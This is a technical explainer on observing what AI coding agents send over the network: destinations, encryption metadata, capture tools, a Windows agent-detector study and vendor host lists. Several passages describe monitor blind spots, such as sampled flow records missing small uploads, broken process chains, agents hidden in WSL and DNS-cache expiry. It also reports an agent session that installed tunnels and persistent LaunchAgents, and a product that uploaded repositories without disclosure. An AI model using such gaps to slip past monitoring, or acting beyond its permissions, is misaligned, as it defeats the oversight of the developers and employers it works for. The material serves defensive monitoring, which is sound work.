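# Monitoring the outbound network traffic of AI coding agents: what destinations, volumes and geography reveal

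## What a coding agent sends, and what encryption leaves visible

An AI coding agent is a program that works on a software project under the direction of a large language model. The program runs on the developer's workstation, where it reads files, runs shell commands and edits code. The model usually runs on servers that belong to the agent's vendor or a cloud company. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the code editor Cursor all work this way. Any project information the model uses therefore has to cross the internet. Network engineers call traffic from the workstation to outside servers egress. Encryption hides the content of nearly all of it but leaves metadata readable: the addresses and names of the endpoints, port numbers, sizes and timing.

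A developer who opens a network monitor while an agent fixes a bug may see a few dozen connections and a rising count of bytes sent. These numbers alone don't show what was sent, because ordinary work produces similar ones. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs on public benchmark tasks and counted it in flows. A flow is all the packets of one connection, which share the same source and destination addresses and ports and the same protocol. In the group of tasks nearest to programming, 516 runs produced 20,471 flows and 33.41 GB, or about 40 flows and 65 MB per run, counting both directions. Individual runs varied a lot, and they took place on cloud servers rather than developers' laptops, but a few dozen connections is clearly not unusual.

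### The agent loop

Most of the traffic follows from how an agent works. Bolin (2026), who helps build Codex at OpenAI, describes its cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The agent puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is an instruction to do something locally, such as run a shell command. The agent runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

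In Bolin's example, the model returns a tool call for `cat README.md`. Codex prints the file locally and includes its text in the next request to OpenAI, so the file leaves the machine without any step that looks like an upload. Test logs, search results and anything else a tool writes to its output leave the same way. The first request, sent before the agent has opened a file, already contains the agent's instructions, the list of available tools, the name of the user's shell and the path of the working directory, which in Bolin's case includes his user name.

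How often a given file leaves the machine depends on the client's design. In January 2026, Codex resent the whole conversation with every model call, a practice called context replay here. If the agent read a README after the third call of a fifty-call turn, the file would leave the machine 47 times, unless the client shortened the history along the way. Bolin acknowledges that the total volume sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI accepted this so that its servers would not have to store the conversation between requests, which suits customers who have contracted for zero data retention.

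Three months later this had changed. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that Codex quickly moved most of its model traffic to WebSocket mode, which keeps one connection open and holds the earlier conversation in the server's memory. The client then sends only what is new, so the README goes out once. The same bug fix can therefore produce very different byte counts on two versions of the same agent. Counting connections has also become less informative, because several parallel conversations can share a single connection, according to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* documentation.

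### Five kinds of egress

A coding agent's outbound traffic falls into five kinds, one of which is model calls. A developer who wants to know what data left the machine has to work out which kind each connection belongs to.

Model calls carry the prompts, including the code and command output the agent has gathered. Claude Code sends these calls to `api.anthropic.com` by default, or to Amazon's or Google's servers if the customer accesses the models through one of those companies.

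Telemetry is the usage, error and diagnostic data that the client sends to its vendor or to an analytics company. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, Claude Code sends two streams. Operational metrics, such as latency and usage patterns, go to Anthropic, and error reports go to Sentry, an outside error-tracking company. Anthropic states that the metrics contain no code or file paths, but the page has no such statement about the error reports. Users can turn off each stream separately, and both are off by default for customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds.

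Login and update traffic adds more host names to the list. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* page lists `claude.ai` and `platform.claude.com` for account login, `downloads.claude.ai` for updates and `raw.githubusercontent.com` for the release notes feed. An update is mainly a download, so it should raise the received counter much more than the sent one.

The tools that an agent runs open their own connections. `git push` contacts the code host and a package manager contacts its registry, just as they would if the developer had typed the command. Add-on tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services, can contact any destination their developers chose, and Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox does not cover these tools. Li and colleagues observed that when Claude Code searches the web, the traffic goes almost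 entirely to the model's servers, which carry out the search, but when it fetches a particular page, the workstation looks up the site's name and downloads the content.

A side upload is a file transfer that the client makes separately from its model calls. The term doesn't imply misconduct. If a Claude Code user runs the `/feedback` command, the client sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. If a user agrees to share a session after a satisfaction survey, the client uploads the transcript and the raw session log. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a July 2026 comparison of five agents, reports that Cursor uploads a project in chunks when the user turns on indexing, which Cursor documents. The same month, an outside researcher caught Grok Build sending entire Git repositories to a storage bucket without disclosing it.

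A host name does not always identify which of these kinds of traffic a connection carries. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the page's host name to `api.anthropic.com` to check it against a blocklist, even if the user's model runs at Amazon or Google. A developer who has moved all model traffic to Amazon may therefore still see a connection to Anthropic. It may be only this check, which Anthropic documents and lets users turn off, but a model call would show the same host name in the monitor.

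Asking whether an agent sends your code is not very useful, because an agent with a remote model has to send the code it works on for the model to read it. (Codex also accepts other model servers, so someone who runs a model on their own machine could avoid external model calls.) Agents differ in which data they send beyond the task, how much of it and to whom. Arize judged that Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot send no more than the task needs. Apart from the Grok Build captures, however, its evidence is the vendors' documentation, and Arize sells software for tracing what agents do. It makes a more durable point about zero data retention, which limits what a company keeps after the data arrives, so turning it on should not reduce the number of bytes sent.

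### One connection, step by step

Claude Code needs an encrypted web connection (HTTPS) to `api.anthropic.com` to make a model call. Setting up that connection takes several steps, and each one reveals some information to an observer on the network path.

The client first gets the server's IP address by sending its host name to a Domain Name System (DNS) resolver. Traditional DNS is unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can see the host name, the time of the query and the address in the reply. The workstation sends no query if it has cached an earlier reply, so the client may have contacted a host even if no lookup appears.

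Next the client contacts that address, normally on port 443. With the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the two sides exchange three short packets to open the connection. The observer can now identify the flow and knows when it started. Some connections instead use QUIC, a newer protocol that opens the connection and sets up encryption together. QUIC runs over UDP, a simpler transport than TCP. It hides much of the control information that TCP leaves readable, such as acknowledgements, but it cannot hide addresses, ports or packet sizes.

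The client and server then perform a handshake using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts the connection. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the client first sends a ClientHello message, which lists the encryption methods and application protocols it supports. The message normally also contains the Server Name Indication (SNI), the name of the host it is connecting to. The server uses this name to pick the right certificate, since one address may serve many sites. The name is sent in readable form. QUIC does encrypt the ClientHello, but any observer can derive the key from the packet, so a monitoring tool can still recover the name. The server replies with its half of a key exchange, and from then on both sides encrypt everything, including the server's certificate. TLS 1.2, an older version that Claude Code also permits, sends the certificate unencrypted.

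When the client sends its request, encryption hides the path part of the web address, the headers (including the credential that identifies the user's account) and the body, which contains the prompt and the code. McCanna likewise explains in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* that an observer can see the destination but not the content. An observer can also see the size, direction and timing of every packet. The client may compress the data first, but encryption itself barely changes the number of bytes, so a 5 MB transfer still looks like roughly 5 MB, whether it contains source code or a screenshot.

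An observer can recognise the packets that close a TCP connection. QUIC encrypts its closing message, so the observer only sees the packets stop. In both cases, the observer can then work out the flow's duration and the total bytes sent in each direction. Some monitoring tools record a flow only when it ends, so if a connection stays open for a whole session, as in WebSocket mode, they show nothing about a large transfer while it is in progress.

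### Hiding the name: encrypted DNS and ECH

The host name is the most useful item on this list for anyone monitoring an agent, and it is exposed in both the DNS query and the SNI. Encrypted DNS protects the query by sending it to the resolver over HTTPS, TLS or QUIC, so observers on the network in between cannot read it, but the resolver's operator still can.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is meant to hide the host name that a client sends in its ClientHello when it opens a TLS connection. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies it as an extension of TLS 1.3. The operator of a site publishes a public key, usually in DNS. The client uses that key to encrypt its true ClientHello, including the host name, and places the result inside an outer ClientHello that carries a public name, typically the hosting provider's. The server continues with the inner message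 if it can decrypt it. Otherwise it completes the handshake using the outer one, and the client then drops the connection and may retry with a newer key. An observer learns which provider the client has contacted but not which of the provider's sites.

ECH protects a site better when more servers look the same from outside. Rescorla and colleagues call these servers an anonymity set, and they note that a provider that gives each site its own ECH configuration shrinks the set to one. The server's IP address stays visible in any case. If a vendor's model servers have an address to themselves, encrypting their name does little to hide them, while a small analytics service behind a large shared provider could be almost completely hidden. ECH also does little good if the DNS query goes out in plain text first.

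ECH can mislead anyone reading captures in two ways. When ECH is in use, the SNI visible in the capture is the outer name, so a monitor that relies on it will attribute the traffic to the hosting provider. The presence of the extension also does not prove that ECH is in use. Under the standard, clients that have no key for a server should send a dummy version filled with random data, a technique called GREASE, which makes real ECH connections harder for networks to single out.

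The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published ECH on 3 March 2026 (IETF, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, 2026). It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. The specification is settled, but Ristić (2026) argues in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* that ECH needs more than the usual client and server upgrades to become effective. Browsers are ahead of other software in adopting ECH. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues used worldwide Firefox usage data and a scan of more than 13 million domains, and found an ecosystem of "extreme centralization".

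Coding agents are mostly not browsers, and the evidence suggests that command-line software often does not use Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). OpenSSL (2026), the project behind a widely used encryption library, added ECH in version 4.0 in April, but programs that use the library don't benefit until their developers add code for ECH. The best documented case is curl, a download tool that agents can run from the shell and whose library git also uses for HTTPS. According to its manual, curl does not attempt ECH unless the user requests it with the *--ech* option, which defaults to "false". Stenberg (2026), curl's founder, wrote in *HTTPS-RR and ECH* at the end of July that he wanted to take the feature out of its experimental stage before the end of the year. At that point, curl still needed wolfSSL or a fork of OpenSSL to support ECH.

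It is less certain whether the agents themselves use ECH. They bring their own network libraries, which may behave differently from curl, and Anthropic's page on enterprise networks does not mention ECH. McCanna's method for Claude Code reads host names from the SNI, which suggests that they were unencrypted when he wrote. For late 2026, it is sensible to assume that an agent's host names are readable unless a check shows otherwise. A single captured ClientHello is enough to check, because it shows whether the ECH extension is present and what name the SNI contains. An employer that depends on these names can also disable ECH by policy on the machines it manages, if the client software obeys the setting.

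### Who sees what

How much of this a person can read depends on where they are on the network. The table assumes an ordinary office connection without a virtual private network (VPN). With a VPN, the internet provider would see a single encrypted stream to the VPN's server and little else.

| Visible field | The user, on the workstation | The employer's network | The internet provider |
|---|---|---|---|
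| Program that opened the connection | Yes | Not from the packets alone | No |
| Which workstation sent the traffic | Yes | Usually | Often only the office's shared public address |
| Host name in the DNS query | Yes | Yes, if DNS is unencrypted or the employer runs the resolver | Yes, if unencrypted DNS crosses its network |
| Server's IP address and port | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host name in the SNI | Yes | Yes, unless the client uses ECH | Yes, unless the client uses ECH |
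| Bytes in each direction, timing | Yes | Yes | Yes, though flows from several machines may be hard to tell apart |
| URL path, headers, account, body | With extra work | Only with a decrypting proxy that the workstation trusts | No |

The developer cares most about the bottom row. Because the keys exist only at the two ends of the connection, an internet provider, or an employer that does not decrypt the traffic, can see only the rows above it. Such an observer can tell that a workstation sent 5 GB to a storage service on a Tuesday afternoon, but would need another source of evidence to tell what the data contained.

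The owner of the workstation can see much more, because they control one end of the connection. Claude Code keeps its session transcripts on disk as plain text for 30 days by default, and anyone can read the source code of the Codex client. The owner can often read the requests too by using an interception proxy, which decrypts and re-encrypts the user's own TLS traffic. Anthropic says that Claude Code works with corporate proxies of this type if the operating system trusts their certificate.

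An employer that manages the machine can usually do the same. The transcripts are the easiest of these to consult, but the client writes them, and they record the conversation with the model. A file that the client uploaded by another route might not appear in them, though it would still have added to the count of bytes sent.

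## Capturing the traffic and tying it to the agent

Of the observers compared above, only the user on the workstation can readily see which program opened a connection. The office router can't show this, but it covers every machine on the network. The table compares six vantage points for observing the traffic, starting with the one closest to the agent.

| Vantage point | What it records | What it misses | Cost |
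|---|---|---|---|
| Per-process counters, application firewalls | Program, remote address, bytes sent | Individual packets; with plain counters, connections that close between two readings | A few minutes; little history from plain counters |
| Kernel event tracing (eBPF, Sysmon) | Process starts, DNS queries and connections, each with its process | Byte counts, in Sysmon's case; processes inside virtual machines | Administrator rights, configuration, large logs |
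| Packet capture on the host | Address, size and time of every packet | The program behind each packet | Administrator rights, disk space, sorting |
| Network namespace or virtual machine | The same, for the agent and the programs it starts | Work that the agent passes to a program outside | More setup; slightly unusual conditions for the agent |
| Router flow records | Addresses, ports, times, packet and byte totals | Program, host name, laptops elsewhere; small flows if the router samples | Access to the router |
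| Proxy logs | Host name, time, often bytes and user account | Programs that bypass the proxy | Running a proxy and making software use it |

### Counters and firewalls

The quickest check uses tools that come with the operating system. Resource Monitor on Windows and `nettop` on macOS list running programs with their connections and how much traffic each one sends. An application firewall, such as Little Snitch for macOS, holds a new connection until a rule or the user allows it. It also keeps a history, so it catches connections that last less than a second.

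These tools report traffic by process, and an agent usually runs several processes. If Claude Code runs `git push`, the tools list the bytes under git, and a developer who watches only Claude Code's row will miss them. Per-process figures are also easy to misread, and the researcher who caught Grok Build's uploads later withdrew an interpretation of such figures.

### Kernel events on Linux and Windows

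Linux and Windows can both log a process start or a new connection as it happens, so the observer doesn't have to be checking at that moment.

On Linux, the usual tool for this is eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small programs to events inside the kernel. eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes AgentSight, a monitor that records an agent's kernel events, intercepts its model traffic and links the two without modifying the agent. An analyst can then match a model's instruction to the command that followed.

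On Windows the equivalent is Sysmon, short for System Monitor. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* describes it as an optional feature of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, and a separate download also exists. Three of its events matter here:

- Event 1 records the start of a process, with its command line and its parent process.
- Event 22 records a DNS query, with the name and the addresses in the answer.
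- Event 3 records a TCP or UDP connection, with the addresses and ports at both ends.

All three contain a ProcessGuid, an identifier that belongs to one process only. Windows reuses its ordinary process numbers, so Russinovich and Garnier (2024), in *Sysmon v15.15*, recommend this field for matching events. Suppose Claude Code runs `git push` over HTTPS. An analyst can trace the connection in four steps:

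1. Find event 1 for `claude.exe` and note its ProcessGuid.
2. Find each event 1 that gives this value as its ParentProcessGuid, then repeat the search for those processes. This leads through a shell and git to `git-remote-https.exe`, the helper that contacts the server.
3. Find event 22 with the helper's ProcessGuid. It gives the name `github.com` and an address.
4. Find event 3 with the same ProcessGuid and address. It gives the time and the ports.

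Event 3 also has a field for the destination's host name, but Sysmon fills it by reverse lookup, asking DNS which name belongs to the address. For a cloud-hosted server, this often returns a generic name, so event 22 is the better source for the host name.

None of this works with the default settings. The built-in version stays off until an administrator enables it, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026). Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* explains that event 3 remains off even then because it produces so many entries. Stevens (2019), in *Sysmon Version 10*, found that DNS logging also needed a configuration file. Logging only connections from `claude.exe` would reduce the volume, but it would discard the `git push` in the example.

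Sysmon also has two gaps that configuration can't fix. The connection event fields listed in EventSentry's *Event ID 3* don't include a byte count, so a login check and a 5 GB upload produce the same kind of entry. Sysmon may also fail to identify the process behind a DNS query when that process ends quickly. In *UtcTime and other fields are wrong in DnsQuery events from short-lived processes*, a user reports that a single `ping` produced a DNS event with a ProcessGuid of all zeros and an unknown process. A `ping` that ran for several seconds didn't have the problem. The user suspected that the notification reached Sysmon after the process had ended. This is one person's report, but agents run a lot of short commands, so anyone relying on DNS events (event 22) should test for it.

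### Packet capture and the isolated agent

The standard tool for seeing individual packets, which neither Sysmon nor a counter shows, is tcpdump. It records the packets passing through a network interface. A laptop's main interface carries traffic from the browser, system updates and everything else, and tcpdump does not record which program sent a packet.

One way to isolate the agent's traffic is to keep only packets to its known servers. McCanna points out that another program may contact the same servers, and that the filter drops any destination the developer did not predict. In his own capture, Claude Code contacted a server of Datadog, a monitoring company, while the telemetry description on Anthropic's *Data usage* page names Anthropic and Sentry. The page may describe a different version of Claude Code, but a filter built from that description would have dropped the Datadog connection.

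Linux users can now also capture traffic by process. *ptcpdump*, a newer tool built on eBPF, can filter by process name or number and adds process information to each packet "when possible". McCanna writes that Linux has no per-process packet capture, but that now applies only to the mechanism tcpdump uses. The firewall built into Linux can't select by process number. Ullrich (2026), in *Selective HTTP Proxying in Linux*, explains that these numbers change constantly and that one program may have several. The firewall can select by user account, so a developer can run the agent under its own account. Ullrich finds this simpler than full isolation but warns that it may pick up unintended traffic.

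McCanna instead isolates the agent in a network namespace, a separate copy of the Linux network stack with its own interfaces, routes and firewall rules. McCanna's procedure has six steps:

1. Create an empty namespace with `ip netns add`. At this point, a program inside it has no route to the internet.
2. Create a pair of virtual interfaces, which works like a cable with two ends, and move one end into the namespace. McCanna gives the outer end the address 10.200.1.1 and the inner end 10.200.1.2, and routes all traffic from the inner end to the outer one.
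3. Let the traffic out. This takes three settings: the kernel must forward packets between interfaces, the firewall must permit it, and a translation rule must replace the private address with the host's real one. If any of the three is missing, packets disappear without an error message.
4. Give the namespace a DNS resolver. McCanna uses Cloudflare's public one over unencrypted DNS, so the queries are readable.
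5. Start tcpdump on the outer end, then start the agent inside the namespace with `ip netns exec`.
6. Use the agent normally, then list the names in the DNS queries and in the SNI of each ClientHello.

McCanna asked Claude Code to fetch the page `example.com` and listed the hostnames it contacted. Eight connections went to `api.anthropic.com`, three to an MCP server he had configured, one to `example.com` and one to Datadog. The connection to `example.com` showed, without decryption, that Claude Code fetches pages directly from the workstation.

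Isolation solves the attribution problem because a new process inherits its parent's network namespace. Any shell, package manager or MCP server that the agent starts sends its packets over the same virtual cable, even if it runs for half a second. The developer doesn't need to know which programs the agent will start, whereas a process filter has to identify each one in time to catch its packets.

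The method can miss traffic when a program inside the namespace uses a program outside it. If the agent starts a Docker container, for example, a background service on the host handles the request, and the container's traffic normally leaves by another route. McCanna's claim that a process can't detect the isolation is too strong, since any program can list its interfaces and find the unusual address. Conditions also differ from normal use. The namespace has its own `localhost`, so the agent can't reach a test server running on the host in the usual way, and McCanna's setup provides only IPv4.

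Creating the namespace this way requires administrator rights. McCanna offers a second script that works without them. He had to write his own capture program for it because tcpdump tries to drop privileges at startup in a way the kernel forbids in that setup. On Windows and macOS, a developer can get a similar result by running the agent alone in a virtual machine and capturing traffic on the machine's virtual network adapter. That capture will also include the guest system's updates and clock checks.

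### Connections that no longer lead back to the agent

Tracing parent and child processes works only while the chain between them is intact. Elastic, a security software company, traced a case from July 2026 in which the chain broke. Claude Code was running on a developer's Mac with its permission prompts turned off. Shells under it logged in to a web address at a free tunnel service and started `cloudflared`, a program that publishes a local service on the internet. The session then installed LaunchAgents, files that tell launchd, the macOS service manager, to start programs and keep them running. A program started this way has launchd as its parent process. Elastic recorded another tunnel program, ngrok, first under a shell and later also under launchd. Someone looking only at the later records would have had no reason to connect ngrok with Claude Code. Elastic could not establish whether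 the developer was managing a private dashboard or something worse was happening.

Editor extensions cause the opposite problem, because they share a process with other software. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that agents in VS Code run inside its extension host alongside unrelated extensions, so a connection from that process could belong to any of them. Desktop apps add background services. On one Windows laptop, Canale and Soulis found a Claude Desktop service and a Codex service that run even when nobody is using the apps.

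Agents in virtual machines are harder to find. Canale and Soulis ran one in WSL 2, the Windows feature that runs Linux in a small virtual machine, and none of the four detectors they tested found it, because Windows lists neither its processes nor its connections. The agent's packets still leave through the laptop's network adapter, so a packet capture there would record them, but not the name of the program that sent them. An agent that runs in the cloud, such as GitHub's cloud coding agent, sends its model calls from a server, so the workstation carries little more than the connection the developer uses to control the agent.

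### Testing a detector on Windows

Canale and Soulis address this problem for employers who need to find agents that nobody approved. They sort agents into nine classes: command-line agents, desktop agents, AI-based editors, editor extensions, programs that run models locally, AI browsers, frameworks, home-made scripts, and supporting software such as MCP servers. They also list six kinds of evidence an agent can leave on a machine: the program's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files and execution history. Claude Code left all six on their test laptop, while a short Python script that behaved like an agent left only a network connection and a shell.

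The script is hard to catch because ordinary software does the same things. Like an agent, `npm install` holds a connection to a server and runs commands. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if their processes and connections look the same and only the identity of the software or the remote service differs. A rule that ignores identity must treat both the same, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless twin. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a better rule could use finer behaviour, such as the rhythm of a model's streamed reply, but they did not test one.

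Their own tool, Agent Detector, therefore starts by looking for connections to AI services. Once an hour, it reads the machine's table of open connections and compares the addresses with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. Many of these services share addresses with unrelated sites, so the tool also reads the Windows DNS cache to see which domain name recently resolved to each address. Anthropic publishes address ranges reserved for its API, so the tool can identify connections to those addresses without a domain name. If a process is connected to an AI service and has also started a shell, the tool reports it as a probable agent.

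The researchers tested it on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which exactly matched agents in the set. They ran each test five times and used the majority result.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known executable names | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a port 443 connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any process with a port 443 connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
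| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. On the laptop's real software, the broader rule also flagged VS Code and Windows Explorer. This supports the argument about twins, although the researchers built the twins themselves and tested only simple rules.

Agent Detector's perfect score deserves less weight. Canale and Soulis disclose that they corrected two of its rules after it failed on these same tests. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs, and the tool found 11 when it ran with administrator rights. The synthetic agents also kept their connections open most of the time, and each scan took place within seconds of the start.

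Two experiments show how much that timing helped. In the first, agents kept a single connection open for six minutes to services that share addresses. The tool could identify a service only while its name was in the DNS cache, and it identified none of the connections after 295 seconds. For OpenAI, the limit was under a minute. An hourly scan would usually miss such a connection. In the second, an agent connected to Anthropic for a few seconds at a time, and the tool found it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. The tool also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary server.

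Most of these misses come from taking snapshots, so a continuous log should do better. Canale and Soulis suggest Sysmon for this but did not test it. An AI coding agent was running their tests, and Agent Detector correctly identified it as the ancestor of a test process, which spoiled the result. They fixed this by starting each test through a small launcher that exited immediately, leaving no running ancestor to find. Sysmon would have logged the launcher's start and its parent, so an analyst could still have followed the chain.

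### Router flow records and sampling

A router can export a flow record for each connection, in a format such as NetFlow or its standardised successor, IPFIX. The record usually contains the addresses, ports, start and end times, and packet and byte totals. It doesn't identify the process that made the connection and usually doesn't include a host name, so an approved editor and an unapproved script that call the same model service from one laptop will look alike. A laptop on home Wi-Fi won't appear in the office's records.

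Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets to save work, and a flow with no sampled packets leaves no record. If a router samples 1 in 1,000 packets at random, the chance that an upload of *n* packets leaves no record is 0.999 to the power of *n*. The table assumes 1,400 bytes of data per packet.

| Packets sent | Data | Expected samples | Chance of no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 KB | 0.05 | 95% |
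| 693 | 1 MB | 0.7 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 4.2 MB | 3 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 70 MB | 50 | About 2 in 10²² |

A 70 MB upload is practically certain to appear in sampled records, but a 70 KB upload, which is enough for a password file or several source files, probably won't. Replies from the server give the router a few more chances to record the connection if it samples both directions. If an agent sends 50 packets to the same service 100 times, the chance that no packet is recorded falls to 0.7%. Sampled records can therefore show that a workstation uses a service regularly, but they can't rule out a single small transfer.

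Sampling also distorts volumes, because the analyst estimates the total by multiplying the sampled count by 1,000. For the 50,000-packet upload, the estimate will typically fall between 60 and 80 MB. If the router samples one packet from the 50-packet upload, the estimate is 1,000 packets, twenty times the true number. It is worth finding out whether a router samples, and at what rate, before drawing conclusions from its byte counts.

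### Proxy logs

Many companies send web traffic through a forward proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of the workstations. To open an encrypted connection, the client tells the proxy which host it wants and then encrypts its traffic. The log can therefore contain the host name, the time and the byte counts without any decryption. Encrypted Client Hello does not remove the name from this log, because the client still has to tell the proxy where to connect. If users must log in to the proxy, the log also shows the account.

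The main gap is software that doesn't use the proxy. On Linux, Ullrich explains, many programs read the proxy's address from the environment variables `http_proxy` and `https_proxy`. The agent's child processes inherit these variables but can ignore them, and a `git push` over SSH does not use them. An employer can close this gap by blocking all other routes out of the network, but this breaks some tools.

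A developer can do something similar for one agent. *httpjail* (Willison, 2025) describes an experimental tool of the same name that isolates a process and sends its web traffic through the tool's own proxy, so every log entry belongs to a known program. By default, the tool blocks everything except web traffic and DNS. DNS queries can also carry small amounts of data, so a developer who wants a complete record should log them too.

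## Reading destinations and ports

A capture from any vantage point consists of records such as "at 14:02 the workstation connected to 203.0.113.25 on port 443". To interpret this, a developer has to find the domain name associated with the address, then the organisation behind it, and then what the agent uses that organisation for. The evidence usually gets weaker at each step.

### From an address to a name

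The DNS reply that gave the workstation the address is a good place to start, because most connections begin with a lookup, whatever protocol they use afterwards.

1. Find the last DNS reply before the connection that contains the address, and note the name the workstation asked for. Some replies pass through an alias. A query for `downloads.example.com` may first return `customer17.example.net` and only then an address. The name in the query identifies the service, while the alias often points to the company that delivers its content.
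2. Read the SNI in the connection's ClientHello and compare it with that name.
3. If neither source gives a name, look up the autonomous system. This is a network run by one organisation, with its own number, and public routing data shows which one announces a given address.
4. Ask DNS for the reverse name of the address. Whoever controls the address block chooses this name, and some addresses have none.

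The DNS reply and the SNI are far better evidence than the other two, because both contain the name that the client used. If they agree, the host name is probably correct. If an editor has recently looked up two services behind the same address, the DNS replies can't show which one a later connection was for, but the SNI normally can. The DNS reply is more useful when Encrypted Client Hello hides the SNI, or when git connects over SSH, which sends no host name.

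The autonomous system often identifies a cloud company rather than the service that rents the server. Reverse DNS usually adds the least information. For a rented Amazon server, it normally returns a generic name that contains the IP address and ends in `amazonaws.com`.

Sometimes the capture contains no matching DNS reply. The most common reason is that the workstation cached the answer before the capture began. Clearing the DNS cache and starting the capture before the agent prevents this. The program may also have sent its own encrypted query, or the address may be written into its code.

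When a vendor has a block of addresses to itself, an address can identify the operator without a domain name. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists 160.79.104.0/23 and 153.61.224.0/22 as the IPv4 ranges where the company's services receive connections. The /23 means the first 23 bits are fixed, so the first range covers 512 addresses, from 160.79.104.0 to 160.79.105.255. A router record with a destination in that range shows a connection to Anthropic, but not whether the workstation made a model call or opened the account console.

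### One address, thousands of customers

Most services don't have their own block of IP addresses. Many use a content-delivery network (CDN), a company that serves its customers' sites from servers in many places. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so a CDN lets many customers share each one. The CDN's server identifies the right customer from the SNI and, after decryption, from the host name inside the request. Someone who has only the address can't identify the customer, because the address behind an agent's telemetry host may also serve unrelated sites, such as a newspaper's.

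With cloud storage, even the host name can be shared. Claude Code versions before 2.1.116 fetched updates from `storage.googleapis.com`, according to Anthropic. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its firewall guide for the coding assistant Copilot, lists the same host for Dart packages, Go modules and a test build of Chrome. Only the path after the host name separates these uses, and TLS hides the path. A developer who sees this name in a capture can't tell from it whether the traffic is a software update or an upload to a private storage bucket, which is where Grok Build sent repositories.

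The organization using an address can also change. Anthropic lists five addresses that it no longer uses and asks customers to remove them from their firewall rules. These addresses are in a Google Cloud block, so another customer could hold them by now. Saving the DNS replies with the capture is therefore safer than looking up the addresses months later.

### What the vendors document

Once an analyst knows the host name, the vendor's documentation can suggest what the host is for. The table covers three agents in their ordinary configuration, and draws on Anthropic's and GitHub's host lists and on OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* and *Sample Configuration*. The two model hosts for Codex come from Bolin's description of the agent loop.

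| Purpose | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | `api.anthropic.com` | `api.openai.com` with an API key; `chatgpt.com` with a ChatGPT login | `*.githubcopilot.com`, `copilot-proxy.githubusercontent.com`, `origin-tracker.githubusercontent.com` |
| Login | `claude.ai`, `platform.claude.com` | `chatgpt.com` | `github.com`, `api.github.com` |
| Telemetry | Anthropic's own servers, Sentry | OpenAI's own servers | `collector.github.com`, `copilot-telemetry.githubusercontent.com` |
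| Updates | `downloads.claude.ai` | Check at startup | Depends on the editor |
| Telemetry switch | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` for metrics, `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1` for errors | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` | None in the firewall guide |

A developer can make the same table for another agent, such as Cursor or Gemini CLI, from its vendor's documentation and a capture of its traffic during ordinary use. Interception can fill gaps in the documentation. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* describes intercepting the traffic of seven popular agentic editors and plugins during standardised tasks.

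Copilot's telemetry has its own host names, so an employer can count or block it without affecting the model calls. This is harder with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*, which covers the desktop app for companies that get their models through another provider, lists `api.anthropic.com` as the destination for Claude Code's usage telemetry. If the command-line version also sends it there, blocking that host to stop the metrics will also stop the agent, so the environment variable is the better way to turn them off. With a ChatGPT login, Codex sends its model calls to the same host as the ChatGPT website, so a router's records may not separate a coding session from a chat in the browser.

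The switches also help identify what an unknown host is for. A developer can run the same small task twice, once with telemetry on and once with it off, and compare the hosts contacted. A host that disappears when `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` is set was probably receiving metrics. Repeating the test several times helps, since a client may send metrics only occasionally. The test can't separate two kinds of traffic that share a host.

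Claude Code's metrics are off by default for customers of the cloud companies, but Anthropic states that since version 2.1.126 they are on if the program that hosts Claude Code sets the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_PROVIDER_MANAGED_BY_HOST`. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` turns off all non-essential traffic at once, but it does not affect the blocklist check before a web fetch.

In Codex, the analytics setting controls only what goes to OpenAI. A company can separately configure Codex to send logs to its own collector through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. OpenAI states that this export is off by default and that it redacts the user's prompts unless the company chooses otherwise. However, one type of log event includes a snippet of each tool's output, so a connection to the company's collector may carry some project content even though its purpose is telemetry.

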